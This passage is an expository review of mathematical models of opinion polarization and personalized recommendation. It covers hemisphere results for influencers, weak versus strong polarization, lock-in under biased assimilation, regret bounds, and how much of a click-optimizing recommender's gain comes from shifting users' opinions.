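A single influencer with unlimited interventions may want as many users as possible to converge to a target opinion. Hązła and colleagues prove that, whatever the target, the influencer can bring at least k users there exactly when some open hemisphere of the sphere contains at least k of the starting opinions. The influencer repeats a message from the center of that hemisphere until everyone in it has gathered there, then moves the group to the target with one or two more messages, each repeated many times. Users in the other hemisphere gather at the opposite point.

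No strategy can do better, as three users at 0°, 120° and 240° show. Suppose some sequence of messages brought all three to one point. An opinion at 60° is a positive mixture of those at 0° and 120°. Because the update is linear before rescaling, it would remain a positive mixture of the two and converge to the same point. But 60° is opposite 240°, and opposite opinions stay opposite, so these two opinions could never meet. The influencer can therefore unite at most two of the three users.

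Finding the best hemisphere can be hard. Picking any hemisphere and switching to the opposite one if it contains more opinions captures about half of them. Hązła and colleagues show that even when some hemisphere contains 99% of the opinions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding one with more than 51%, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of users.

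The hard cases involve many topics. With a small fixed number of topics d, the influencer can check the hemispheres defined by each group of d opinions, roughly nᵈ of them for n users. An efficient algorithm also exists if the best hemisphere still contains most of the opinions after a strip along its edge is removed. The hardness result limits how many people an influencer can win over, but the population can still split. If opinions start evenly spread, picking a message at random and repeating it splits the users about equally and does almost as well as the best strategy.

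In the case closest to a myopic recommender, the influencer intervenes only once. Two users are neutral about a new product, and their existing opinions are 120° apart (an inner product of −0.5). The influencer can link the product to any of the existing topics. With η = 1, the message that best appeals to both users raises each one's opinion of the product to about 0.22 and their inner product to −0.13. The message that best appeals to one of them raises that user's opinion of the product to 0.33, but lowers the other's to −0.21 and their inner product to −0.63.

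If a purchase requires an opinion of 0.3, only the divisive message leads to any purchases. Hązła and colleagues call the difference between the two resulting inner products the polarization cost and prove that it is never negative. But if the two users already agree to some extent, either message brings them closer, even the divisive one.

### Opinions that look polarized but never settle

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) studied this model in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*. At the time, the published theorem for random interventions covered only two topics. They asked how much the result depended on its symmetry, and found that polarization can mean different things in a random process.

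Under *strong polarization*, the distance between the population and the set of polarized populations converges to zero with probability 1. Under *weak polarization*, the probability that this distance exceeds any given tolerance at time t tends to zero as t increases. A weakly polarizing population will almost certainly be close to polarized at any given late time, but it may still leave that state again and again.

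In their example, each intervention is one of two perpendicular messages, (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability, and η = 1. Before rescaling, (1, 0) doubles the first entry of every opinion and (0, 1) doubles the second. The order of the interventions makes no difference. If D is the number of times (0, 1) has appeared minus the number of times (1, 0) has, the ratio of a user's second entry to their first is its starting value times 2 to the power D.

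D is a symmetric random walk: at each step it goes up or down by one with equal probability. If one user starts at (0.6, 0.8) and another at (0.8, 0.6), they are about 16° apart. When D is 6 or more, both users are so close to (0, 1) that only about half a degree separates them. When D is −6 or less, both are equally close to (1, 0). After 10,000 interventions, D has a 96% chance of being in one of these ranges, and the chance approaches 100% with more interventions.

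But a symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often. Each time, every user is back at exactly their starting opinion, and these two are 16° apart again. This happens about 79 times on average in the first 10,000 steps. The returns become rarer but never stop, so the population polarizes weakly but not strongly.

A third user, at (0.6, −0.8), agrees with the one at (0.6, 0.8) on the first topic and disagrees on the second. When D is large and positive, the two are near (0, −1) and (0, 1) and look like complete opponents. When D is large and negative, both are near (1, 0) and look like complete allies. Over unlimited time they alternate between these states, so a single snapshot can be misleading.

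The matrix theorem doesn't apply here because both matrices leave the two axes in place and so fail the irreducibility condition. Small changes to the example restore strong polarization. If one message appears 51% of the time, D drifts in one direction and returns to zero only a finite number of times. If the messages are not quite perpendicular, the matrix theorem applies. Even so, a nearly balanced process can behave like a balanced one for a long time. With a 51 to 49 split, the drift in D takes about 2,500 interventions to match its typical random fluctuation.

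Another limit of the example is that a user at exactly (1, 0) and another at exactly (0, 1) are both at fixed points, so they never move and never polarize, even weakly. Gaitonde and colleagues generalize fixed points to *invariant distributions*, probability distributions over populations that another random update leaves unchanged. For continuous update rules, they prove that the expected share of time spent near polarization tends to 100% from every starting population exactly when every invariant distribution contains only polarized populations. The two users on the axes violate this condition. Weak polarization therefore requires users to have zeros in the same places, as almost all users do if their opinions come from a continuous distribution.

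#### All-or-nothing reactions and parties

Gaitonde and colleagues also prove strong polarization for two other rules, with any number of topics. Interventions don't have to be uniformly random, as long as the probability of every region of the sphere stays between two fixed positive multiples of its uniform probability.

In the *signed model*, users react to which side of an issue they are on, not how strongly they hold that view. The rule adds η·v to the opinion if the affinity is positive and subtracts it if the affinity is negative. With η = 1 and an intervention at 0°, users at 89° and 91° move to 44.5° and 135.5°. Under the original rule, they would move only to about 88° and 92°.

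Lasting agreement is possible despite these large jumps, because an issue can separate two users only if they are on opposite sides of it, and the chance of this is at most proportional to the angle between them. As they get closer, this chance falls geometrically, so the total chance of another separation can stay below 1. Gaitonde and colleagues show that, from any starting point, the probability of polarizing is at least some fixed positive number. If this holds at every step, whatever has happened before, polarization occurs with probability 1.

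The *party model* adds social influence. A random issue divides the population, and each user moves toward the opinions of people on the same side and away from those on the other side. The issue only determines who is on which side. Users can give different weights to different people, and some weights may be zero. Strong polarization follows if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through other people.

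### People who influence each other

A broadcaster or a shared issue could be what drives the split in all of these models. Alidou, Baligács and colleagues (2024), in *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange*, remove both. At each step, chance selects two people, i and j, and j influences i. The new opinion of i is

u_i + f(u_i·u_j) · u_j, rescaled to length one,

where f determines how i reacts to agreement or disagreement. Nobody else changes. Since people no longer undergo the same sequence of changes, the argument from shared matrices is not available.

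The 2024 theorems cover two classes of reaction function. *Active* functions always produce a reaction of at least some minimum size, as in the signed model, and lead to polarization with any number of topics. *Stable* functions are continuous and have the same sign as the affinity, so agreement attracts, disagreement repels and complete indifference has no effect. They include biased assimilation, where f is η times the affinity, and a rule in which agreement attracts more strongly than disagreement repels. For stable functions, Alidou and colleagues prove polarization for any number of people with two topics, and for three people with any number of topics.

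The one exception for stable functions is a population that divides into groups whose opinions are exactly perpendicular to each other's. People in different groups then have no effect on one another, so the division lasts forever. Alidou and colleagues call such a population *separable*. If the starting opinions are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the population is not separable, with probability 1. Separability is more plausible among real people, since someone who cares only about cooking and someone who cares only about cars would have perpendicular opinions.

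Unlike the opinions of users who receive random broadcasts, people's opinions in this model converge, each to some shared vector or to its opposite. Every population arranged this way is a fixed point, because a conversation between two people whose opinions are already identical or opposite changes neither of them. These fixed points are stable but not asymptotically stable. After a small disturbance, people line up again, but they may do so along a slightly different line.

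#### Why three topics are harder than two

The difficult cases are populations that are almost separable. Alidou and colleagues call a population *inactive* if every pair of people is nearly perpendicular, nearly identical or nearly opposite. A conversation then changes very little, because people who are nearly perpendicular barely react to each other, and people who are nearly identical or opposite have almost no distance left to move. An inactive population consists of nearly perpendicular clusters, each gathered tightly around a single line.

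A proof of polarization has to show that a population can't remain in such a state forever. Two people on their own would escape it easily. With η = 1 and a starting affinity of 0.001, each conversation roughly doubles the affinity, so it passes 0.5 after ten.

With two topics, opinions lie in a plane, so two people who are nearly perpendicular to a third must be nearly identical or opposite to each other. There are therefore at most two clusters. Alidou and colleagues show that any population that is not separable can reach a state where, after reversing some people's opinions, everyone has a positive affinity for everyone else. The number of conversations needed has a limit that is the same for every starting point. Any particular sequence of conversations of that length has a positive chance of occurring next, so one that leads to this state will occur eventually. From then on, people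 only draw closer together, up to sign.

With three topics, the number of conversations needed has no such limit. Suppose Ana has an affinity of 0.001 with both Ben and Cara, who have an affinity of −0.001 with each other. Reversing one person's opinions changes the signs of two affinities, so reversals can't make all three positive. One affinity has to change sign on its own. But when Ben influences Ana, their affinity rises from 0.001 to about 0.002, while hers with Cara falls by only about 0.000001. The closer the three are to perpendicular at the start, the more conversations the sign change takes.

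In *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) solved this problem for ordinary biased assimilation when all pairs are equally likely to meet. They proved that every non-separable population polarizes with probability 1, for any number of people and topics.

The proof tracks the logarithm of the largest absolute affinity between members of different clusters. A single conversation can lower it, for instance when some members of one cluster slightly agree with another cluster, others slightly disagree, and their influences cancel out. But a limited number of conversations can make the signs consistent, after which contact between the two clusters strengthens the link. Over long enough blocks of time, the logarithm therefore rises by at least a fixed amount on average, like a random walk with upward drift. It eventually becomes large enough for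 people in different clusters to affect each other noticeably.

The clusters must also stay tight while this happens. Otherwise the population could become active only because one cluster loosened, then tighten and return to its earlier state. Alidou and colleagues prove that the clusters are still tight at that point with probability at least 0.7. Two of them then have a fixed chance of merging. An inactive population has no more clusters than there are topics, so repeated mergers eventually leave only one.

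#### How far the 2025 theorem reaches

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The closer a population starts to perpendicular, the longer it can take to polarize, and no time limit holds for all populations. Over a realistic period, people could remain in separate communities with almost unrelated interests, even though the theorem guarantees that these communities eventually line up.

Consensus also counts as polarization, and it is certain if everyone starts close enough together. Two large camps form only from some starting populations. If people's starting opinions are drawn independently from a distribution in which each opinion is as likely as its opposite, and attraction and repulsion are equally strong, the camps are nearly equal in size. For 101 people who polarize under these conditions, Alidou and colleagues' 2024 bound gives at least a 97% chance that each camp has between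 35 and 66 members. When attraction and repulsion differ in strength, the only evidence comes from simulations. In 1,000 runs with 100 people and four topics, where attraction was nine times as strong as repulsion, the camps still tended to be about the same size.

Finally, the proof requires every pair of people to have some chance of interacting. The chances can be unequal, but none can be zero, so the proof doesn't cover a social network in which people hear only from their friends. The party model allows such networks, but it requires a steady supply of random issues that divide the whole population at once.

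## The view that personalization pulls each user toward one available item

Sending each user something different need not produce the alignment that shared messages do. Dean and Morgenstern keep the biased-assimilation update of Hązła and colleagues but let the recommender choose an item q for each user separately from a finite catalog. All vectors have length one.

In this setting, individual tastes converge. If a user likes something in the catalog at the start, their taste converges to one particular item, which depends on their initial taste and on what the platform stocks.

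### One item, shown again and again

If the recommender keeps showing the same item q, the user converges to q if their initial affinity for it is positive, and to −q if it is negative. The proof follows the affinity a = p·q through one update. Before rescaling, the new preference vector is p + η·a·q. Its inner product with q is (1 + η)·a, and its squared length is

1 + 2ηa² + η²a² = 1 − a² + (1 + η)²·a².

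Rescaling divides the vector by its length, so the new affinity a′ satisfies

1/a′² = [1 − a² + (1 + η)²·a²] / [(1 + η)²·a²].

Subtracting 1 from both sides leaves a simple recursion:

1/a′² − 1 = (1/a² − 1) / (1 + η)².

The quantity 1/a² − 1 is the squared tangent of the angle between the user and the item, so each showing divides the tangent by 1 + η. After t showings,

1/a(t)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/a(0)² − 1).

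The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the affinity approaches either 1 or −1. It can't change sign, because each update multiplies it by a positive number. A user with an affinity of exactly zero never moves. (The printed proposition has −t in the exponent, but its proof gives −2t.)

Suppose η is 0.1 and the initial affinity is 0.5, so the user starts 60° from the item. The squared tangent of this angle starts at 3. After 10 showings it is 3/1.1²⁰, or about 0.45, and the affinity is 0.83. After 20 showings the affinity is 0.97 and the user has turned by about 46°. In the limit the user turns by 60°, and the inner product of their taste with their original taste falls from 1 to 0.5.

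The user's taste turns within the plane that contains their starting taste and the item, so interests unrelated to the item all shrink by the same factor. If the item is purely about cooking, a user whose tastes for cooking, travel and music start at (0.5, 0.6, 0.62) is at about (0.97, 0.17, 0.18) after 20 showings. They still like music slightly more than travel, but have little interest in either.

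Dean and Morgenstern also allow the step size to shrink as η/(t + s), where η and s are positive whole numbers. If both are 1, the steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the tangent after t showings is its initial value divided by t + 1. The user still converges to the item, but only because the steps add up to infinity. With steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the tangent shrinks by a factor of only about 3.7, and a user who starts 60° from the item never gets closer than about 25°.

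### Why a greedy recommender never changes its mind

A greedy recommender is free to switch items at every step. Dean and Morgenstern do not spell out why it keeps choosing the same one, but the argument is short. Suppose the recommender has access to the user's affinities, and the best item has affinity a₁, which is positive. Some other item has affinity a₂, and its inner product with the best item is c. Showing the best item changes the two affinities, before rescaling, to

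a₁ + η·a₁ and a₂ + η·a₁·c.

The best item's lead therefore grows by η·a₁·(1 − c), which is positive because two different vectors of length one have an inner product below 1. Rescaling then divides every affinity by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. The best item stays the best, so the recommender shows it again, and the user converges to it.

After rescaling, the lead can be smaller than before, but it never disappears. For example, with items at 0° and 60° and a user at −60°, the affinities are 0.5 and −0.5, a lead of 1. Once the user reaches the first item, the affinities are 1 and 0.5, a lead of 0.5.

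When all vectors have length one, the item with the highest affinity is also the closest in direction. The items therefore divide the sphere of possible tastes into fixed regions, with boundaries halfway between neighboring items, and users who like their nearest item never leave its region. Each item is an asymptotically stable fixed point. When a user's taste is close to an item, each showing of that item multiplies the angle between them by about 1/(1 + η), or 0.91 for η = 0.1.

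Dean and Morgenstern give all vectors the same length for simplicity, but the lock-in depends on the items having equal length. Suppose the recommender can show a user at (0.6, −0.8) either (1, 0) or a longer item, (1.5, 1). The user's affinities for them are 0.6 and 0.1, so the recommender starts with the first. With η = 1, showing it twice turns the user far enough toward it that the longer item now has the higher affinity, and the recommender switches.

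Lock-in can occur without biased assimilation. Schüepp and colleagues prove a similar result for anchored averaging when creators' content never changes and users have no friends. Their greedy recommender always picks the creator closest to the user's opinion, and each update moves the user along a straight line toward that creator. Every point on the line is closer to that creator than to any other, so the recommender's choice never changes. The anchor can still stop the user short of the creator's position.

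*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reports simulations of mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. The simulated recommender had 1,000 random items and had to estimate the user's taste from noisy ratings. Greedy selection and showing one arbitrary item every time both led the user to a repeatedly recommended item.

### When the user dislikes everything on offer

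If every affinity is negative, a greedy recommender shows the item that the user dislikes least. By the same calculation, showing that item reduces its lead by η·|a₁|·(1 − c) before rescaling, because its affinity a₁ is negative. Another item can then overtake it.

Suppose η is 0.1, item A is at 0°, item B is at 100°, and the user is at 225°. The user's affinity is −0.71 for A and −0.57 for B. The recommender shows B, which pushes the user away from B and closer to A. After two showings the user is just past 230° and dislikes A slightly less than B, so the recommender switches to A, which pushes the user back. The recommender keeps switching from then on, and the user stays within three degrees of 230°, directly opposite the midpoint between the items, with affinities of around −0.64 for both.

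With a step size of at most 1, a greedy recommender can never escape from this situation. Showing the least disliked item changes any other affinity by at most η·|a₁| before rescaling. Every other affinity is at least |a₁| below zero to begin with, so none can become positive. (An exactly opposite item could be an exception, but the user would already like it.)

A recommender could escape by showing B 22 times in a row, which would move the user past 270°, where they would begin to like A. Showing only A from then on would bring the user's affinity for A close to 1. The greedy recommender switches away from B after two showings because A is marginally better at that moment.

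Few users will dislike everything in a large and varied catalog, so this case is rare. If the catalog contains an item and its exact opposite, the problem disappears except for users who are indifferent to both and like nothing else in the catalog.

### High ratings from almost any item

The best possible affinity is 1 per step, so a recommender that repeats a liked item loses 1 − a(t) at step t. This loss is never more than 1/a(t)² − 1, which shrinks geometrically. Adding up the geometric series gives Dean and Morgenstern's regret bound for a constant step size:

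R ≤ (1/a(0)² − 1) · (1 + η)² / [(1 + η)² − 1].

This constant comes from the proof; the printed statement has η² + 1 in place of (1 + η)². For the user who starts 60° from the item, with η = 0.1, the bound is 3 × 1.21/0.21, or about 17.3. The total regret stays below this bound however long the recommender runs, and is actually about 4.5.

The bound is far above the actual regret for users who barely like the item at first. With an initial affinity of 0.01, the bound is about 57,600, whereas the actual total regret is about 42. As the initial affinity approaches zero, the regret grows only with the logarithm of the affinity's inverse.

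Even a poor choice of item therefore lowers the average rating only slightly in the long run. Suppose one recommender shows an item with an initial affinity of 0.9 and another shows one with an initial affinity of 0.1. Over 10,000 steps at η = 0.1, the average rating is 0.9999 for the first and 0.998 for the second. But the first turns the user's taste by 26° and the second by 84°, which leaves almost nothing of the original taste. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would think both recommenders had found something the user already liked.

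Dean and Morgenstern conclude that under these dynamics a policy can do well by changing users while learning very little about them. They also say that any algorithm will have vanishing average regret if it eventually shows content with positive affinity (content on the user's side of the sphere). This is too broad, because the algorithm also has to settle on one item. If it alternated between two liked items 60° apart, the user's preferences would stay between them, with an affinity of about 0.87 for each, and the losses would never stop. Their second policy does mix items, but it is meant to keep preferences where they started.

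The result also requires users' preferences to keep responding strongly enough to recommendations. When the step size shrinks as η/(t + 1), the loss per step eventually falls in proportion to t^(−2η), so the total loss is finite only if η is greater than 1/2. Dean and Morgenstern use whole-number values of η, which meet this condition. At η = 1/2, the user still converges to the item, but regret grows with the logarithm of time.

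Checking a system's predictions would not reveal the problem either. In the averaging model of Lankireddy and colleagues, the recommender's estimate equals the user's current taste at any resting point of the average dynamics. If the recommender picks items uniformly at random, that taste is the average of all the item vectors, so even a perfect estimate carries no information about what the user liked before using the platform. If the recommender almost always shows the apparent favorite, the resting point is a single item, and which item it is depends partly on the user's initial taste.

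### One bit of information about the user

So far the recommender has had access to the sign of the user's affinity. Dean and Morgenstern show that it can learn the sign from noisy ratings with an *explore-then-commit* algorithm, which tests for a fixed period and then makes a permanent choice. In the version on their poster, the recommender shows an item q a fixed number of times and adds up the ratings. If the total is negative, it shows the opposite item, −q, from then on. Otherwise it continues with q.

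If the recommender runs for T steps in total, the test takes σ²·log(T)/c² of them, where σ measures the noise in the ratings and c is a lower bound on the size of the initial affinity. Suppose T is 10,000, the initial affinity is 0.5 in size, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The test then takes 37 showings. If the user's taste were fixed, the recommender would have about a one in 850 chance of choosing the wrong side. With η = 0.1, the chance is about one in 20 million, because the showings strengthen the user's initial liking or dislike of q.

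Testing the disliked item doesn't delay the user's convergence, because a user who dislikes q moves toward −q throughout the test. By the time the recommender switches, they already like −q almost as much as possible. In the example, the total regret is about 70 if the test uses the disliked item and 4.5 if it uses the liked one.

Regret now grows with the logarithm of T, because a wrong choice adds more regret over a longer run, so the test must be longer to make a wrong choice less likely. The average regret per step still goes to zero, even though the recommender has learned only which half of the sphere the user started in, which is far less information than a taste vector with 20 entries contains.

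Instead of exact opposites, the algorithm in the full paper uses two items more than 90° apart, one that the user likes and one that they dislike, and picks one at random to test. Because of the angle between the items, pushing the user away from the disliked one can't make them dislike the other. Dean and Morgenstern leave open how the platform would find such a pair for a user whose taste it hasn't learned yet. An item and its exact opposite would work for every user except those indifferent to both, but it is hard to say what the exact opposite of a cooking video would be. The length of the test also depends on the strength of the user's initial affinities, which the platform would have to guess.

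### Mode collapse, and why the catalog matters

Under a greedy recommender, users who start in the same item's region and like that item all converge to it. The distance between any two of them therefore shrinks to zero, an effect Dean and Morgenstern describe as mode collapse.

Whether the whole population also polarizes depends on which items exist.

Suppose users' tastes are spread evenly around a circle. With items at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a greedy recommender produces four equal clusters, and no user's taste moves by more than 45°. With items only at 0° and 180°, it polarizes users into two opposite camps. With 360 items spaced one degree apart, no user's taste moves by more than half a degree, so the distribution of tastes hardly changes.

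A narrow catalog can produce something close to polarization even without opposing content. If the only items are at 0°, 10° and 20°, about 56% of users like at least one of them and end up at one of the three. The other 44% dislike all three, and with a small step size the recommender drives them to near 190°.

Personalization can drive apart users who start near the boundary between two items' regions. With items at 0° and 90°, two users who start at 44° and 46° end up 90° apart, while two who start at −44° and 44° end up with identical tastes. Final tastes can therefore vary more than initial ones even when there are fewer items than users, as happens with 100 users spread between 44° and 46°. Dean and Morgenstern say that having fewer items than users makes final tastes vary less, which is plausible for a population spread across many regions.

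Stocking an item close to every user's taste is much harder in many dimensions than on the circle. In 20 dimensions, the low end of the usual range for such models, only about 1% of all directions lie within 60° of a given item. If a platform has 1,000 items pointing in random directions, a typical user's closest item is about 49° away, and a greedy recommender will turn the user's preferences by that much. Reducing the typical distance to 26° would take around 50 million items. Real catalogs are not random, and platforms presumably stock more of what their users already like, so the actual distances could be much smaller. Items may also move as creators adapt to their audiences. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) prove in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* that several separate clusters can persist even then, provided that the recommender shows each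 user only the few most relevant creators.

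## The view that anchored users settle at a shifted but moderate opinion

Under biased assimilation, a user who repeatedly sees an item they like, even slightly, moves all the way to that item. If every new opinion also includes a fixed share of the user's original one, the user moves only part of the way and settles there. Rossi and colleagues study this anchored case with one user and one political issue. They give formulas for how far a recommender that optimizes for clicks shifts the user, and how much of its success comes from that shift.

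The user's opinion follows the anchored average introduced earlier, with weight α on the anchor x(0), β on the present opinion and γ on the latest article, which is either +1 or −1. The running example uses α = 0.20, β = 0.70, γ = 0.10 and an anchor of 0.3, meaning the user mildly favors the +1 side.

### A limit on drift under any recommender

If the user sees only +1 articles, their opinion converges to (α·x(0) + γ)/(α + γ), or 0.533 in the example. If they see only −1 articles, it converges to −0.133. No sequence of articles can move their opinion outside this range, because replacing a −1 article with a +1 article can only raise later opinions. This follows from the update alone, so it holds however the recommender chooses articles and whatever the user clicks.

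The range has width 2γ/(α + γ), which is two-thirds in the example for any anchor. If α is zero, the range covers the whole scale from −1 to 1. So opinions stay moderate only if the anchor has enough weight compared with the articles.

The weight β affects only how fast a user's opinion settles. If two users have the same anchor and see the same articles, their disagreement shrinks by 30% at each step, so less than 3% of it remains after ten steps. The direct effect of past articles on a user's opinion therefore fades quickly, and any longer-lasting effect of early luck must come from the recommender's click records.

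### Two possible outcomes

The recommender starts by showing one article from each side, in random order. After that, with probability 1 − ε it shows an article from the side with the higher click rate so far, and with probability ε it shows one from the other side. If the click rates are tied, it picks a side at random.

Suppose the +1 side stays ahead. The average position of the articles is then (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. The expected opinion stops changing when it equals its own update, which gives

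x₊ = [α·x(0) + γ·(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ).

If the −1 side stays ahead, the same calculation gives

x₋ = [α·x(0) − γ·(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ).

With ε = 0.05, the limits in the example are 0.5 and −0.1. A recommender that picks articles at random has ε = 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.2.

These are limits of the expected opinion, and the actual opinion keeps fluctuating. A −1 article leaves the next opinion 0.2 lower than a +1 article would. When +1 is ahead, the user's opinion typically stays within about 0.06 of 0.5.

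Under the click rule ½ + ½·x·r, a user with an opinion of 0.5 clicks on 75% of +1 articles and 25% of −1 articles. Since 95% of the articles are +1, the overall click rate is 0.725. If −1 stays ahead, the user clicks on 55% of −1 articles and 45% of +1 articles, and the overall rate is 0.545. In general, the two rates are ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)·x₊ and ½ − ½(1 − 2ε)·x₋. The click rate for random articles is 0.5.

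Rossi and colleagues find that most of their simulated users end up more extreme than their anchors. According to the formulas, if the side the user already favors stays ahead, the user becomes more extreme unless their anchor is already beyond 0.9. If the other side stays ahead, the user crosses to it, but becomes more extreme only if their anchor was within 0.18 of neutral. The user in the example who ends up at −0.1 has changed sides and become milder.

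Mariano and Frasca, who design recommenders for networks of anchored users, cite this model as an account of how extreme opinions and engagement can reinforce each other. The model does show this feedback, but the anchor stops it at a fixed distance.

### When either side can win

The +1 side can stay ahead in the long run only if the user clicks on it more often than on the −1 side. The difference between the two click rates is x₊ itself, so x₊ must be positive. By the same reasoning, −1 can stay ahead only if x₋ is negative. Both outcomes are possible when the anchor lies between

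−(γ/α)·(1 − 2ε) and (γ/α)·(1 − 2ε),

which is between −0.45 and 0.45 in the example. Two users with identical anchors and weights can therefore settle at 0.5 and −0.1. The recommender's strong preference for whichever side is ahead creates these two resting points, whereas a random feed has only one.

Early luck helps decide between +1 and −1. After the example user's first two articles, there is about a 41% chance that +1 has the better record and about a 13% chance that −1 does. Otherwise, the two sides are tied.

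A lead becomes harder to overturn as the records grow. After 1,000 articles with +1 ahead throughout, the user has seen about 50 articles from the −1 side and clicked on 12 or 13 of them. Matching the +1 side's record would have taken about 38 clicks.

#### What is derived and what is simulated

The formulas for the two limits assume that one side eventually keeps its lead, but Rossi and colleagues do not prove that this must happen. Their evidence is many simulations, including 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each anchor with the weights and ε of the example. The runs split into two groups close to the predicted opinions, and both outcomes occurred at about the anchors the formula predicts. An early lead can reverse, however. In one simulation with different weights, the user saw mostly −1 articles at first and mostly +1 articles later.

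The derivation is also slightly imprecise for the early steps. It averages over users for whom one side has led so far, but does not update that average when it narrows the group to users for whom that side also leads at the next step, who tend to have somewhat different opinions. The error is small once the records are long, because a single click hardly changes a long record.

Outside the band, the formula for the losing side gives an opinion that cannot last. With an anchor of 0.9, for instance, x₋ is +0.3. A user with that opinion would click on +1 articles more often than −1 articles, so the −1 side would lose its lead.

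Rossi and colleagues also simulated 116 combinations of the three weights. For a neutral user, each side won about half the time under every combination. For a user with an anchor of 0.33, a sharp, straight boundary separated the weights for which +1 always won from those for which either side could win. The band formula predicts such a boundary at γ = 0.37α.

### How much of the click gain comes from moving the user

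Rossi and colleagues define *opinion distortion*, D, as the difference between the user's expected opinion under the recommender and under random articles. In the example it is +0.3 or −0.3. They define the click gain, G, in the same way, and find that

G = ½ · (α/γ) · x(0) · D + ½ · ((α + γ)/γ) · D².

If the user's opinion had stayed at 0.2, its level under random articles, a feed of 95% +1 articles would have raised the click rate from 0.5 to 0.59. This gain of 0.09 is the first term, and it comes from matching what the user already liked. The second term, 0.135, comes from moving the user's opinion from 0.2 to 0.5. So 60% of the recommender's improvement over a random feed comes from changing the user's opinion.

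If the feed settles on −1, the first term is −0.09 because the feed goes against the user's original leaning. The second term is still 0.135, for a net gain of 0.045. The extra clicks come from changing the user's mind, but a platform that compared this feed with a random one would see more clicks and might conclude that personalization was working.

The choice of baseline also matters, because a random feed itself pulls this user's opinion from 0.3 down to 0.2. Measured from the anchor instead, the two outcomes are shifts of +0.2 and −0.4, so crossing to the other side is twice as large a change.

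#### The effect of more exploration

The formula linking G and D does not contain ε, so the user's weights and anchor determine which combinations of click gain and distortion are possible. The platform picks one by setting ε. The table shows the combinations for the example user.

| ε | Opinion if +1 leads | Click rate | Opinion if −1 leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.725 | −0.10 | 0.545 |
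| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.687 | −0.07 | 0.527 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.592 | cannot last | – |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.545 | cannot last | – |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.500 |

More exploration reduces both the distortion and the click rate. It also narrows the band in which either side can end up ahead. Once ε exceeds 0.2, the −1 side can no longer stay ahead with this user. At ε = 0.35, the average article is at 0.3, the same as the user's anchor, and the expected opinion stays there. The platform gets 18 fewer clicks per 100 articles than at ε = 0.05.

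#### Biased clicks, unbiased absorption

Every headline has the same weight in this model, clicked or not, so the user's only bias is in what they click. Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative, arguing that a user influenced only by clicked articles would show a stronger bias. That may not be true when the feed is already one-sided. If unclicked articles had no effect and their weight went to the user's present opinion instead, the example user would settle at about 0.47 rather than 0.5 with +1 ahead. The clicked articles would be slightly more one-sided than the whole feed, but the user would ignore more than a quarter of what they saw.

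### A population can look unchanged while its members move

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) applies the same update to a large population. Everyone has the same weights but their own anchor, and items can take any position on an unlimited scale. The recommender recommends a random item at regular intervals. In between, it repeats the past item that earned the highest reward. The reward is higher the closer an item is to the user's opinion when it is recommended.

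The theorems cover the two ends of this range. At one end, the recommender never explores again after the first item, and each user converges to a weighted average of their anchor and that item. The anchor's weight is α/(α + γ), or two-thirds with the weights used above. The distribution of opinions converges to the corresponding mixture of anchors and items.

Suppose the anchors and items follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. With an anchor weight of two-thirds, a typical user moves by about 0.47σ, and the spread of opinions shrinks by about a quarter. As the anchor weight approaches zero, the final distribution becomes identical to the original, so a survey of the population would find no change. Yet the typical user has moved by 1.41σ, as far as if everyone had swapped opinions at random.

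If the recommender draws a new random item at every step, the distribution of opinions also converges. The items' effects largely cancel out, and with the weights above they add a spread of only 0.14σ around each user's average position. Lanzetti and colleagues also prove that the part of the distribution that comes from the items resembles a bell curve when β is close to 1, but their bound on the difference shrinks so slowly that it guarantees little for ordinary values of β.

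Neither theorem describes personalization, because in both the choice of item does not depend on how the user reacts. Lanzetti and colleagues simulate the cases in between. When anchors were weak, the settings that moved individuals the most tended to change the overall distribution the least.

### Many users, one popularity score

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate 500 users of a video feed, with no theorems. Each user's opinion changes according to

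x(t+1) = λ · [w · r(t) + (1 − w) · x(t)] + (1 − λ) · x(0),

where r(t) is the video's position, λ is the user's susceptibility and w is the fraction of the video that the user watches. People watch more of a video that agrees with them, so absorption is biased here, unlike in the model of Rossi and colleagues. A video that the user disagrees with still pulls them toward it, but only weakly.

The recommender scores each video position using the user's own likes and watch time and the position's share of all users' recent likes. It then chooses by softmax, so higher-scoring positions are more likely to appear. Davidson and Ye run 50 simulations of 1,000 steps each for every setting.

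The results depended heavily on how many positions the videos could take. When videos existed only at −1 and +1, likes and watch time both exceeded 90% of their maximum, and opinions became much more extreme and more spread out. When Davidson and Ye added a neutral position, it went viral and opinions gathered around it. With three to nine positions, extremity and spread both fell, most clearly when one was neutral. With 11 or more, users could find videos close to their own opinions, and the distribution of opinions changed little.

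We cannot credit the moderation to variety alone, because popularity with other users made up half of the recommender's score in all these runs. When Davidson and Ye varied this share with 11 positions available, extremity and spread rose if popularity counted for less than half and fell if it counted for more. A feed based only on each user's own behavior might not have moderated opinions in the same way.

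Most of the runs also used weak anchors, with λ = 0.9. Under the update, a user's opinion can never be further from their anchor than λ times the distance from the anchor to the furthest video, so a neutral user's opinion can shift by up to 0.9. If such a user saw only +1 videos, their opinion would settle at about 0.90, compared with about 0.14 if λ were 0.2.

Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with λ = 0.2 and describe the results as similar, but the effect changed direction in tests with 21 positions and users who started out mostly moderate. When λ was 0.9, extremity and spread rose, by about 69% and 34% once the recommender strongly favored the top-scoring videos. When λ was 0.2, both fell at every setting.

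### Users who click less when they notice drift

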